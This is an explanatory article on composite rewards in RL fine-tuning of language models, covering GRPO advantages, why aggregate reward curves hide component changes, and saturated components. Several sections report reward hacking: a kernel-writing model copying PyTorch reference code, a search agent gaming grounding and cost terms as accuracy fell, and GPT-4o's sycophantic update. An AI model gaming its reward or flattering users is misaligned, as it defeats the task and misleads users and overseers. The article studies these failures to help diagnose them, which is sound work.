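# Reporting reward components separately in RL fine-tuning

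## What is a composite reward, and what does its training curve show?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and usually to imitate example answers. In RL fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) separates two main uses. One is to teach a model what people prefer, using scores derived from human judgments. The other is to improve a model at mathematics or programming, where a program can check the result.

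Developers often want a response to have several qualities. A maths model, for example, should get the answer right, format it so that software can find it, and avoid padding the solution. Developers usually score each quality separately and add up the scores. The total is called a composite reward, and each score is a component. Training software plots the average total over time, and many people judge whether a run is going well from that curve alone.

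### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, here maths problems. The current model answers each problem several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a reward. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout scored than the ones it is compared with, and uses the advantages to adjust the model's parameters.

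The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, summarizes that adjustment as the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled text more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the text was. A positive number makes the text more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The updated model then answers the next batch, and the process repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

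The scores usually come from one of three sources, the simplest of which is programmed checks. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library TRL, gives two typical examples. One is a pattern match that returns 1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags and 0 if not, and the other compares the boxed final answer with the reference answer. Such checks take little compute and are consistent, but they are very literal. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that correctly worked out that an egg seller makes 18 dollars a day but then garbled the last line, so the answer extractor read "1". This is why a format score is so often used alongside a correctness score.

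A learned reward model is a separate network that gives a whole response one score. Developers typically train it on pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one, so it can cover qualities that nobody knows how to write a rule for, such as tone. A model judge is an ordinary language model with grading instructions in its prompt. *Read Before You Use* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses the open model gpt-oss-20b to compare each response with the reference answer and award 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 during training. On 300 responses, this judge agreed 85.7% of the time with the different model that the researchers used for evaluation.

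### Adding the scores up

For a reward with K components, the composite reward of one rollout is

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

Here r1 to rK are the scores, and w1 to wK are the weights, which the developer normally fixes before training. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticises the practice of summing all the components and running the standard algorithm on the total, but describes it as the usual approach. TRL takes this approach by default. It accepts a list of scoring functions, which can mix reward models with programmed checks, and gives each a weight of 1 unless the user sets another.

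Composite rewards vary considerably in practice. For grade-school maths problems, Ghosh and colleagues give 2.0 for a correct answer, 0.5 for each of three features (the required tags, a numeric answer and the expected structure), and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. The maximum is 3.7, and a response with the wrong answer can still score 1.7 if it meets every other criterion. *ReasonXL* (2026), a project on reasoning in German, Italian, Spanish and French, includes a binary score for correctness, a language score with weight 0.2 and a format score with weight 0.1. A small language-identification model produces the language score.

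Penalties fit the same formula, as components that never go above zero. *Read Before You Use* adds a length penalty to the judge's score. The penalty is zero until the response is twice as long as the reference answer, then falls linearly to −0.5 at four times the reference answer's length. With a ten-word reference answer, a thirty-word response loses 0.25.

The sum depends only on each component's weight multiplied by its score. A score of 0 or 2 with weight 1 gives the same reward as a score of 0 or 1 with weight 2, so the 2.0 that Ghosh and colleagues assign for correctness is effectively a weight.

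Now take a maths model with three components, each worth 0 or 1. Correctness is 1 if the final answer matches the reference, format is 1 if the response uses the required tags, and length is 1 if the response stays under a set limit. The weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for each of the other two:

R = 1 × correctness + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × length

### From rewards to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, is a very widely used algorithm for this kind of training. It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt. The advantage is

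A = (R − m) / s

where R is the rollout's reward, m is the mean reward of its group and s is the standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Suppose the maths model answers one problem four times:

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Length | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, tagged, short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | +1.22 |
| B: right, untagged, long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C: wrong, tagged, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
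| D: wrong, untagged, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.22 |

The mean is 1.0, so the four rewards differ from it by +1, 0, 0 and −1, and the squared differences add up to 2. The table, like the worked examples of Liu and colleagues, divides this sum by one less than the number of rollouts, which here is three. Taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.816, so the nonzero advantages are about ±1.22 (1 / 0.816). Dividing by four instead would give ±1.41. For a fixed group size, the choice of divisor only scales every advantage by the same factor.

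Rollout B solved the problem and rollout C did not, but both have total rewards equal to the group mean. Both therefore get an advantage of zero, and the reward does not push the model towards B or away from C. If correctness were the only component, B would have received an advantage of about +0.87 and C about −0.87. On this prompt, the format and length scores cancelled the correctness score for half of the group, which cannot be seen from the totals alone.

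If the developer multiplied all three weights by ten, the rewards and their standard deviation would both be ten times larger, so the division would leave the advantages unchanged. The absolute height of the reward on a plot therefore doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. Some variants skip the division, and TRL offers that as an option.

GRPO then applies A to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout. To limit how far a single batch can move the model, it removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction (20% by default in TRL). Group sizes differ between projects. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, TRL samples 8 by default, and Ghosh and colleagues compared 4 with 16.

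Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, uses the same kind of limit, but instead of averaging a group to get its comparison point, it trains an additional network, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come at each token. The advantage measures how far the outcome was above or below that prediction, so it can differ from token to token within one response. The additional network takes more memory, and Wang and colleagues count four models that a standard PPO set-up for human preferences must hold at once: the one in training, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model. A composite reward enters PPO much as it enters GRPO, as a single total, so PPO doesn't separate the components either. However, the cancellation in the table depends on the comparison within a group and would not take exactly that form in PPO.

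### What the aggregate curve plots

The aggregate curve is the plot of the average total reward against training steps. At each step the software takes every rollout in the batch, computes R for each, and averages:

(1/B) × (R1 + R2 + ... + RB)

where B is the number of rollouts. Hugging Face defines TRL's logged "reward" this way, as the overall average after the weighted sum across scoring functions. The RLHF Book gives the same average as the practical estimate of what RL tries to maximise, so it isn't an arbitrary thing to plot. But the prompts are training prompts, the scores are the training scores, and each step brings a different batch, so some of the wobble in the curve is just easier and harder problems coming up.

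What does the average leave out? Most obviously, which component moved. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each point on the aggregate curve equals

w1 × (average r1) + w2 × (average r2) + ... + wK × (average rK)

The mean reward at each step combines K component averages into one number, so when K is above one, the components cannot be recovered from it. In the table, every component averages 0.5 and the mean reward is 1.0. If the mean reward later rises to 1.3, correctness may have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 with nothing else changed, or format and length may both have risen to 0.9 while correctness fell to 0.4. The model solves many more problems in the first case and fewer in the second, so the total can rise while the model exploits an easy component. A component curve, which is the same plot for one component before its weight is applied, would distinguish the two cases.

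The average also hides how the rollouts for one prompt differ from each other, and under GRPO those differences are all that the model learns from. Imagine a second group in which all four rollouts look like C: wrong, tagged and short. Its mean reward is 1.0, the same as before, so it adds exactly the same amount to the curve. But no rollout differs from the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches nothing, which is what happens when components stop varying. There is something slightly odd about using this plot to monitor GRPO at all. The algorithm subtracts the group mean before it does anything else, so the curve displays precisely the quantity that the update throws away. (A plot of the average advantage would be worse still, since the advantages in a group always add up to zero.)

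Finally, the average cannot show that the intended result improved. That takes a held-out metric, which measures the result but is not part of the training reward. Ghosh and colleagues trained three small models on grade-school maths. Reward and test accuracy both rose quickly over roughly the first 500 steps, so the reward curve was of some use. But DeepSeek-7B had the highest total reward, while the most accurate model was a distilled one with 1.5 billion parameters. Truncation may partly explain the mismatch. The smaller model wrote 450 to 500 tokens per answer against a cap of 512, and an answer that hits the cap can lose its closing tags and the points that go with them. Ghosh and colleagues tracked accuracy and total reward but not the format scores, so this remains a guess.

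They also trained the same models on multiple-choice science questions. The training reward rose substantially, but test accuracy changed only modestly. On outside benchmarks, the maths-trained models beat their starting points in 58 of 72 comparisons, and the science-trained models did so in 28 of 72. Some of that gap surely comes from the tasks themselves and not from how the reward components are added up. Still, reward rose and then levelled off in both cases, so the two reward curves alone gave little reason to expect such different results.

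### Components are not reasoning steps

Splitting a reward into components means scoring each criterion separately, such as the right answer and the tags. This is easy to confuse with credit assignment, which tries to work out which tokens or reasoning steps raised or lowered the reward.

One variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* is an example of credit assignment. A reward model scores every reasoning step of every rollout, and the algorithm standardises those scores across the whole group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores for the steps that end at or after it. A mistake therefore counts against its own step and the text before it, but not against later text. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this variant did better than the version with one score per response. Its only criterion was the quality of each step, so there were no separate components to plot.

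Developers just as commonly do the reverse, logging correctness, format and length on separate plots while GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the table, the tokens in rollout A's tags, algebra and final answer all get an advantage of +1.22. Component curves might show that correctness is falling across the batch, but they can't show the line of algebra where the solutions go wrong.

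## How can the total reward rise while the model gets worse at the task?

Each point on the aggregate curve is a weighted sum of component averages, so the change between two points is the weighted sum of the changes in those averages:

change in average R = w1 × (change in average r1) + ... + wK × (change in average rK)

The total reward can rise even when one component falls, if gains in the other components more than make up for it. Suppose a model answers questions by searching a collection of documents, and its reward has two components. Correctness has weight 1, and grounding, which measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer, has weight 0.5.

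| | Weight | Earlier | Later | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Grounding | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Total | | 0.65 | 0.75 | +0.10 |

The model gets fewer questions right than before, and its reward has gone up.

Grounding starts at 0.50 and cannot exceed 1, so with its weight of 0.5 it can add at most another 0.25 to the total. Correctness could therefore drop from 0.40 to 0.15 before the total fell below its starting value of 0.65. In any composite reward, the largest drop that the other components can offset is the sum of each one's weight times the amount it can still rise. For the maths model with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and every component at 0.5, that sum is 0.5, so the model could stop solving problems altogether and still keep its reward at 1.0 with perfect format and length scores. Penalties count too, because removing a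 penalty of 0.2 raises the total as much as earning 0.2.

### Why training goes for the easy points

RL makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, whichever component gave them their score. How fast a component rises depends on how often the current model already earns it and how much the model's behaviour must change to earn it more often. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about the author's own training runs and how they failed, "Whichever term is easiest to move dominates." Grounding is often easy to raise because a single habit, working phrases from a retrieved page into the answer, earns reward on nearly every question, whereas getting the answer right takes different searches and different facts each time.

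Easy points lower correctness only when the behaviour that earns them also makes right answers less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, each search subtracts 0.1, and on some set of questions the model gets 50% right with four searches and 30% right with one. Four searches then earn 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average, and one search earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training will favour the single search, even though correctness has the largest weight and every right answer here outscores every wrong one.

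The conflict can also appear within one group of rollouts. *GDEPO* (2026) points out that if the correct rollouts in a group have a lower average total reward than the whole group, at least one of them must lie below the group mean, so GRPO gives it a negative advantage and makes every token in it less likely. This can happen even when the correct rollouts average more than the whole group. Suppose the maths model answers a problem four times. Two rollouts are correct, tagged and short (2.0 each), one is correct but untagged and long (1.0), and one is wrong but tagged and short (1.0). The mean is 1.5, so the long, untagged correct rollout gets an advantage of −0.87, the same as the wrong one. With correctness as the only component, that correct rollout would have received +0.5.

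The problem is worse when the model can't solve the task, because an exploit may then be the only way to earn a reward. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, ran into this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model often copied the PyTorch reference solution, or wrapped it in error-handling code, instead of writing its own low-level code. Since it rarely produced a working program of its own, the copies were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified their advantages. If one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward and the other seven get zero, its advantage is about +2.47, whether the reward is 1 or 0.1. If four earn the same reward and the other four get zero, each of the rewarded rollouts has an advantage of about +0.94.

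Switching to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model reduced the problem but didn't end it. On tasks that called for merging several operations into one program, the new model merged the trivial ones and left the compute-heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

When Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO on summed rewards, the correctness score began to fall after roughly 400 steps. They describe this as a partial training collapse.

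### Verma's search agent

Verma gives a more detailed account of a run that went this way. The model, with 4 billion parameters, answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Earlier versions, trained on correctness alone, often answered from memory when they should have searched. Accuracy could not reveal this, since an agent that guesses well and an agent that reads its sources can get the same score. Verma therefore built a reward with five components:

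| Component | Sign | What it measures | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | + | Word overlap between the answer and the reference | Wrong answers |
| Grounding | + | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Guessing from memory |
| Cost | − | Number of tool calls or turns | Excessive searching |
| Redundancy | − | Similarity between queries | Repeated searches |
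| Action validity | − | Malformed tool calls | Drift away from the tool's format |

The correctness score is F1, which gives partial credit between 0 and 1. It rewards an answer for containing the words of the reference and marks it down for extra words. The composite reward was a plain linear sum:

R = 1.00 × F1 + wg × grounding − wc × cost − wr × redundancy − wa × invalid actions

The formula leaves the last four weights as symbols, so an outsider can't work out how much each component contributed. But all the behavioural terms applied in full whether or not the answer was right.

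Verma's timeline of the run compares the training score with exact match on held-out questions. Exact match gives credit only when the final answer is the same as the reference.

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Grounding | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Improving | Controlled |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | About 88% | About 1 |
| 1,302 | Collapse | Bad | Misleading | Not given |
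| 1,416 | Collapse again | Bad | Not given | Not given |

By step 1,000, the agent had lost about a quarter of its held-out accuracy, although the training score still looked good. Around step 1,302 the run collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma suspected the limit was the cause and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the problem was rewarding each component independently, and then made the behavioural rewards proportional to correctness.

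The second collapse is good evidence that the original length limit was not the whole problem. It is weaker evidence against the linear sum, because Verma changed the limit but not the reward. Verma also trained an agent on F1 alone, which collapsed and was stopped at around step 600, so a run can collapse without any behavioural components to exploit. In a separate comparison of reward designs, the agent with the linear sum did not collapse, although its performance declined. The evidence therefore links the linear sum more strongly to the gradual loss of accuracy than to the final collapse.

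It is also unclear what the agent was doing. Verma writes that it learned to search a lot and to produce answers that looked grounded, but the timeline shows it making about one query at step 1,000. The reward would encourage this, because it penalized every tool call and a single query can't repeat an earlier one and incur the redundancy penalty. The agent may have found a passage, borrowed its wording and stopped, which would also fit the grounding score of 88%. Verma also writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but exact match had already dropped by step 1,000.

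It is also unclear whether F1, the correctness component, fell during training, because Verma reports exact match on held-out questions but gives no F1 training curve. If F1 fell, the run is a real example of the pattern in the first table, where gains in other components offset the loss. But F1 might have held steady while exact match fell. In a sample log entry from the book, an answer that begins "Ouagadougou is the capital" gets an F1 of 0.31 and an exact match of 0. An agent that drifts towards wordy answers can therefore continue to earn partial credit while failing the stricter test, in which case there may have been no loss in F1 to offset. This possibility fits Verma's finding that many of the agent's later errors on one benchmark were imprecise final answers drawn from the right evidence.

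It is unclear whether the drop of 6.9 points is more than noise, because the account of this run gives neither the number of held-out questions nor the number of random seeds (independent repeats of the training). Verma used about 36 questions per dataset early in the project and 500 later. If the average covers six datasets, as in Verma's main benchmark comparison, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±8 points with 36 questions per dataset, which would put the drop within the noise, and ±2 points with 500, which would put it well outside.

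Verma reports that two 500-question evaluations of a later agent gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and had not worked out why. That gap is larger than the drop in the linear-sum run. Verma also estimates that, given the run-to-run variation in these experiments, establishing a 5-point difference between two designs takes about 16 runs of each. One author's account of one run illustrates how the failure can unfold, but it cannot establish how often linear sums cause it.

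### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case affected many more people, but outsiders know much less about it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

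OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes RL training on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The sycophantic update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

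Adding a reward component can raise the total while making the model worse at the task, even if the old component and its weight stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, so training favours the honest answer. Now add user approval with a weight of 1, and suppose the honest answer scores 0.5 for approval and the flattering one 0.9. The totals are 1.3 and 1.5, so training now favours the flattering answer, which has a higher total but a lower primary score. With these invented numbers, the order flips when the weight on approval exceeds 0.5.

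Before launch, the offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, were generally positive, including those that tested behaviour. The A/B tests, in which a small number of real users tried the new version, were also generally positive. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

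The A/B tests were a poor check on this problem. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the metrics it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on that feedback should do well on a test that counts it, even with new users, because the metric isn't held out from training.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI published no component curves, and its account neither gives the weights nor identifies the primary signal. The primary score may have fallen during training or risen more slowly than it would have without the new signal. Either would fit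 the phrase "weakened the influence", but only a fall would match the pattern in the opening table.

### Trade-off, exploitation or a bad measure

A developer may knowingly accept lower correctness in exchange for a gain on another reward component, so a rising total with falling correctness isn't always a sign that something has gone wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that tended to mix languages in its reasoning, especially Chinese and English. The developers added a reward component equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this component slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

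In the same project, Guo and colleagues also saw what they considered exploitation. One reward component came from a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another model judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. Even so, when they trained against this reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. They attributed this to biases in the reward model. In the second RL stage of the final model, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

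Their explanation is plausible, but the two curves aren't enough to confirm it. The same curves could appear if the model became more helpful in everyday conversation and worse at programming, a trade-off nobody chose. Showing exploitation would require checking the responses and finding that the helpfulness score had risen without a matching rise in actual helpfulness.

A component can also measure the wrong thing before training has put any pressure on it. The maths grader, for example, read a garbled 18-dollar answer as "1" even though the response was not an attempt to trick it. Thumbs-up data may have the same problem. It records approval accurately enough, but approval is only loosely related to whether an answer is good for the person who asked.

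In the opening example, all three explanations would produce the same rise from 0.65 to 0.75. The developer may accept fewer correct answers in exchange for answers that readers can trace to a source. The model may have learned to paste in retrieved sentences whether or not they are relevant. Or the grounding score may count shared words, so that an answer contradicting its source has always scored well.

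People can tell these cases apart by grading a sample of responses for grounding at the start of training and again later, then comparing their grades with the component's scores. If the grades and scores disagree at the start, the component is a bad measure of grounding. If they agree at first but diverge as the score rises, the model is exploiting the component. If they still agree at the end, grounding has improved, and the developer has to decide whether the improvement was worth the lost answers.

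## What happens when a component stops varying?

GRPO learns from reward differences between rollouts for the same prompt, so a component affects the update only if its score varies within the group. Suppose every rollout in a group scores c on a component with weight w. The component then adds wc to every total reward and to the group mean, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Adding the same number to every reward also leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages are the same as they would be without the component.

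A component is saturated when nearly all rollouts get the same score on it, even if that score is zero rather than the maximum the word suggests. If all the solutions to a maths problem are right, correctness adds 1 to every total, and if all of them are wrong, it adds 0. In both cases it adds nothing to any rollout's advantage in GRPO.

### A group of four, early and late in training

Suppose a model answers one maths problem four times. Each answer's reward is its correctness (0 or 1) plus a style score between 0 and 1 from a model judge, each with weight 1.

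| Rollout | Correctness, early | Style, early | Advantage, early | Correctness, later | Style, later | Advantage, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | +0.78 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.26 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | −0.78 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.31 |
| D | 1 | 0.3 | +0.95 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.78 |

The mean total rises from 0.75 to 0.925, so this prompt raises the aggregate curve. But the model now gets the problem wrong every time, so the correctness reward provides no training signal on this prompt until a rollout happens to be right again.

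The later advantages are about as large as the early ones, even though the rollouts now have nearly identical rewards. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's four totals, which has fallen from 0.58 to 0.096. Early on, the gap of 1 between a right and a wrong answer produced a difference of about 1.7 in advantage. Later, a style gap of 0.2 produces a difference of about 2.1. If the judge's scores vary by 0.1 or so between readings, a good part of this update is noise. Skipping the division, as TRL allows, would make the style advantages small again, but correctness would still contribute nothing.

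If style stopped varying too, the standard deviation would be zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage would be zero. Many set-ups also penalise the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy, and only this penalty would still change the model on that prompt.

The constant matters only when the spread is about as small as the constant itself. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives the constant as 0.000001, so even a spread of 0.01 produces full-size advantages.

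### Telling mastery from a dead signal

A spread of zero could mean that the model has mastered a component or that it never earns it. The mean separates the two:

| Mean score | Average within-group spread | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the maximum | Near zero | The model has mastered the component, or the check passes almost anything |
| Near the minimum | Near zero | The model almost never earns it, so the signal is dead |
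| In between | Large | The component still separates rollouts |
| In between | Near zero | The model always passes on some prompts and always fails on others |

The mean and spread of the reward for each prompt are more informative than batch averages. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) estimated both for thousands of prompts, using ten responses to each. On two datasets, one of questions about stories and one of tables to describe in a sentence, many prompts had a low mean and almost no spread, and RL struggled to improve them. On a dataset of film reviews, most prompts with little spread already had a high mean, so they had little room to improve.

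A 0/1 component starts to lose its signal well before the model is perfect. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, a group of G rollouts is all-pass or all-fail with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 78% when p is 0.97. Larger groups lower the figure, and with 64 rollouts and p at 0.97, the formula gives 14%. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* found 14 to 16% in simulations of that size, although its reward measured how often the sampled answers agreed, not whether they were right.

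### The spread of a sum

The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, of a composite reward within a group is

Var(R) = w1² Var(r1) + ... + wK² Var(rK) + 2 × (the sum of wj wk Cov(rj, rk) over all pairs of components)

The covariance Cov(rj, rk) is positive if the same rollouts tend to score high on both components, and negative if rollouts that score high on one tend to score low on the other. In the early group of four, correctness contributes 0.333 to the variance, style contributes 0.003 and the covariance is zero, so correctness accounts for 99% of the total. In the later group, the variance is 0.009 and all of it comes from style.

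A plot of the total spread would have caught that change, because the spread fell to a sixth of its earlier value. But the total spread can also stay perfectly steady while one component's spread disappears. Take the maths model with weights 1 for correctness and 0.5 each for format and length:

| | Correctness | Format | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
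| Later | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

The mean, the spread and all four advantages are the same in both rows, so nothing computed from the totals would show that training has switched completely from rewarding correctness to rewarding format and length. In the earlier row, the whole variance of 0.333 comes from correctness. In the later row, format and length contribute 0.083 each, and the other 0.167 comes from their covariance, because the same two rollouts pass both checks.

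Conversely, the total reward can stay constant while every component varies, if negative covariance between the components offsets their variances. As before, a correct rollout that is long and untagged totals 1.0, as does a wrong one that is short and tagged. The model therefore learns nothing from a group with two of each.

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) use the variance formula to argue that a composite reward protects training from zero spread. They claim that the total spread cannot vanish while any component still varies, unless the components are perfectly anti-correlated. This holds for two components but not for three. If three rollouts each meet a different one of three equally weighted criteria, they all score the same, yet the correlation between any two criteria is only −0.5. Exact cancellation is unlikely, though, especially with continuous scores, so adding components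 usually keeps some spread in the total. But as the table above shows, that spread may have nothing to do with correctness.

### Differences between prompts and within groups

Spread also depends on which rollouts are being compared. For a batch made up of equal-sized groups, the law of total variance states that

variance across the batch = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

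This is exact when each variance is computed by dividing by the number of rollouts, rather than by that number minus one. GRPO uses only the differences measured by the first term. The second term reflects differences in difficulty between prompts, which GRPO removes when it subtracts each group's mean.

Two batches might each contain two maths problems, with four rollouts per problem. In one batch, the model gets each problem right twice and wrong twice. In the other, it always solves one problem and never solves the other. Both batches have a mean correctness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the first batch, all the variance is between rollouts of the same problem, so every rollout gets a nonzero advantage from correctness. In the second, all the variance is between problems, so the advantage from correctness is zero for every rollout and the model learns nothing from it.

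If a 0/1 component has batch mean p, its variance across the batch is p(1 − p), so its batch-wide standard deviation adds no information to the curve of its mean. A useful plot would show the standard deviation within each group, averaged over groups, so it matters which version a training library logs.

When a component's mean is near its minimum or maximum possible value, its curve shows that there is little spread within groups. If 99% of rollouts pass a format check, at most 8% of groups of eight can contain a failure. At a mean of 0.5, though, anywhere from none to all of the groups could contain both passes and failures.

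### How often groups lose their spread

Groups with no spread can be very common. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the log of a standard GRPO run on competition-style maths problems with eight rollouts per group. They found zero-spread groups in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77%), with the share rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. They also counted more than 46 million wasted tokens. That is about 580 tokens per rollout if each affected step had eight rollouts, so a "step" here was probably a single group.

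Yu and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't go away as the model trains. Groups whose answers all get the same reward do waste computation, but the rising count of these groups doesn't separate those that were all correct from those that were all wrong. A model that is learning well will produce more and more all-correct groups, so the rise could be a sign of success.

Other projects track similar quantities. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, the shares of groups with little or no spread tended to grow during training. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) plots the within-group spread and the share of prompts with identical rewards for three models on grade-school maths, and both shift during training. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss and accuracy curves can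 look stable while this happens, and proposes a separate metric for it.

Yuan and colleagues report an even sharper decline. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check claims against source documents and show its evidence and reasoning. They write that when the reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, the within-group spread shrank to about 0.05 by step 350. The model made essentially no progress on held-out claims, where its score was 64.9 before RL and stayed below 65.

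That 0.05 is hard to interpret. The table behind it lists the lowest and highest advantages, which shrink from −0.15 and +0.12 to −0.05 and +0.04, not the spread of the rewards. By the GRPO formula, any group of eight that contains both right and wrong verdicts must have at least one advantage with a magnitude of 0.94 or more. The 0.05 might be an average over groups, most of them with zero spread. If the average within-group spread was 0.05, rewards differed in only about 9 to 14% of groups. The mean reward was still 0.41, so by the law of total variance roughly nine-tenths of the variance would lie between prompts, with the model nearly always right on some claims and nearly always wrong on others. That would explain the stall, but it is a reconstruction.

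The *EP-GRPO* and *SEVA* figures both describe the spread of one total reward, so they can't show whether correctness, format or style would have stopped varying first in a composite reward.

The closest evidence on individual components comes from their averages. Yuan and colleagues also trained their model on a composite reward in which format, evidence alignment and reasoning carried 70% of the weight. The share of well-formed responses rose from 72% to 100%, and the alignment score rose from 0.917 to 0.997. Both levelled off by about step 150, but the held-out score kept climbing, reaching 69.0 at step 350. They attribute the continuing signal partly to format errors in 28% of responses. Those errors had almost disappeared by about step 150, so the later spread in rewards must have come mainly from other components.

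The near-perfect alignment score is also weaker evidence of mastery than it looks, because the scoring rules don't check whether the quoted passages support the verdict. They check that the model has filled in the evidence fields, used a permitted label and kept the quotations within certain lengths. A model can therefore reach a mean near 1 with no spread left by meeting these requirements, without having learned to support its verdicts with evidence.

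In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) plot separate reward curves for a model that identifies aircraft types, flower species and the like. The components level off at different times, format among the first. They argue that a saturated format reward dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward, so they standardise each component separately. A saturated format reward does raise the aggregate curve, but GRPO subtracts it out once every rollout in a group earns it. It can therefore dilute the accuracy reward only while some rollouts still fail the format check.

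### Reward variance and the size of the gradient

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the expected reward fastest, and its length measures how strongly the reward responds to a small change in that direction. In their 2023 paper, Razin and colleagues proved that for any single prompt

length of the gradient ≤ C × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

The factor C depends on the maximum response length and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The mean reward does not appear, so the gradient can vanish even when the model is doing badly. This happens for much the same reason as in GRPO. Each response contributes to the gradient in proportion to how far its reward is from the mean, so if all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, none contributes much. The researchers proved a similar result for PPO.

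Their experiments used two small, old models, GPT-2 and T5-base. On the questions about stories, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. When they first trained the model to imitate correct answers, RL reached 0.54. Raising the learning rate and sampling more randomly did not help. To test whether poor exploration was the cause, they also built classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the gradient exactly. RL still made very slow progress on examples whose rewards varied little.

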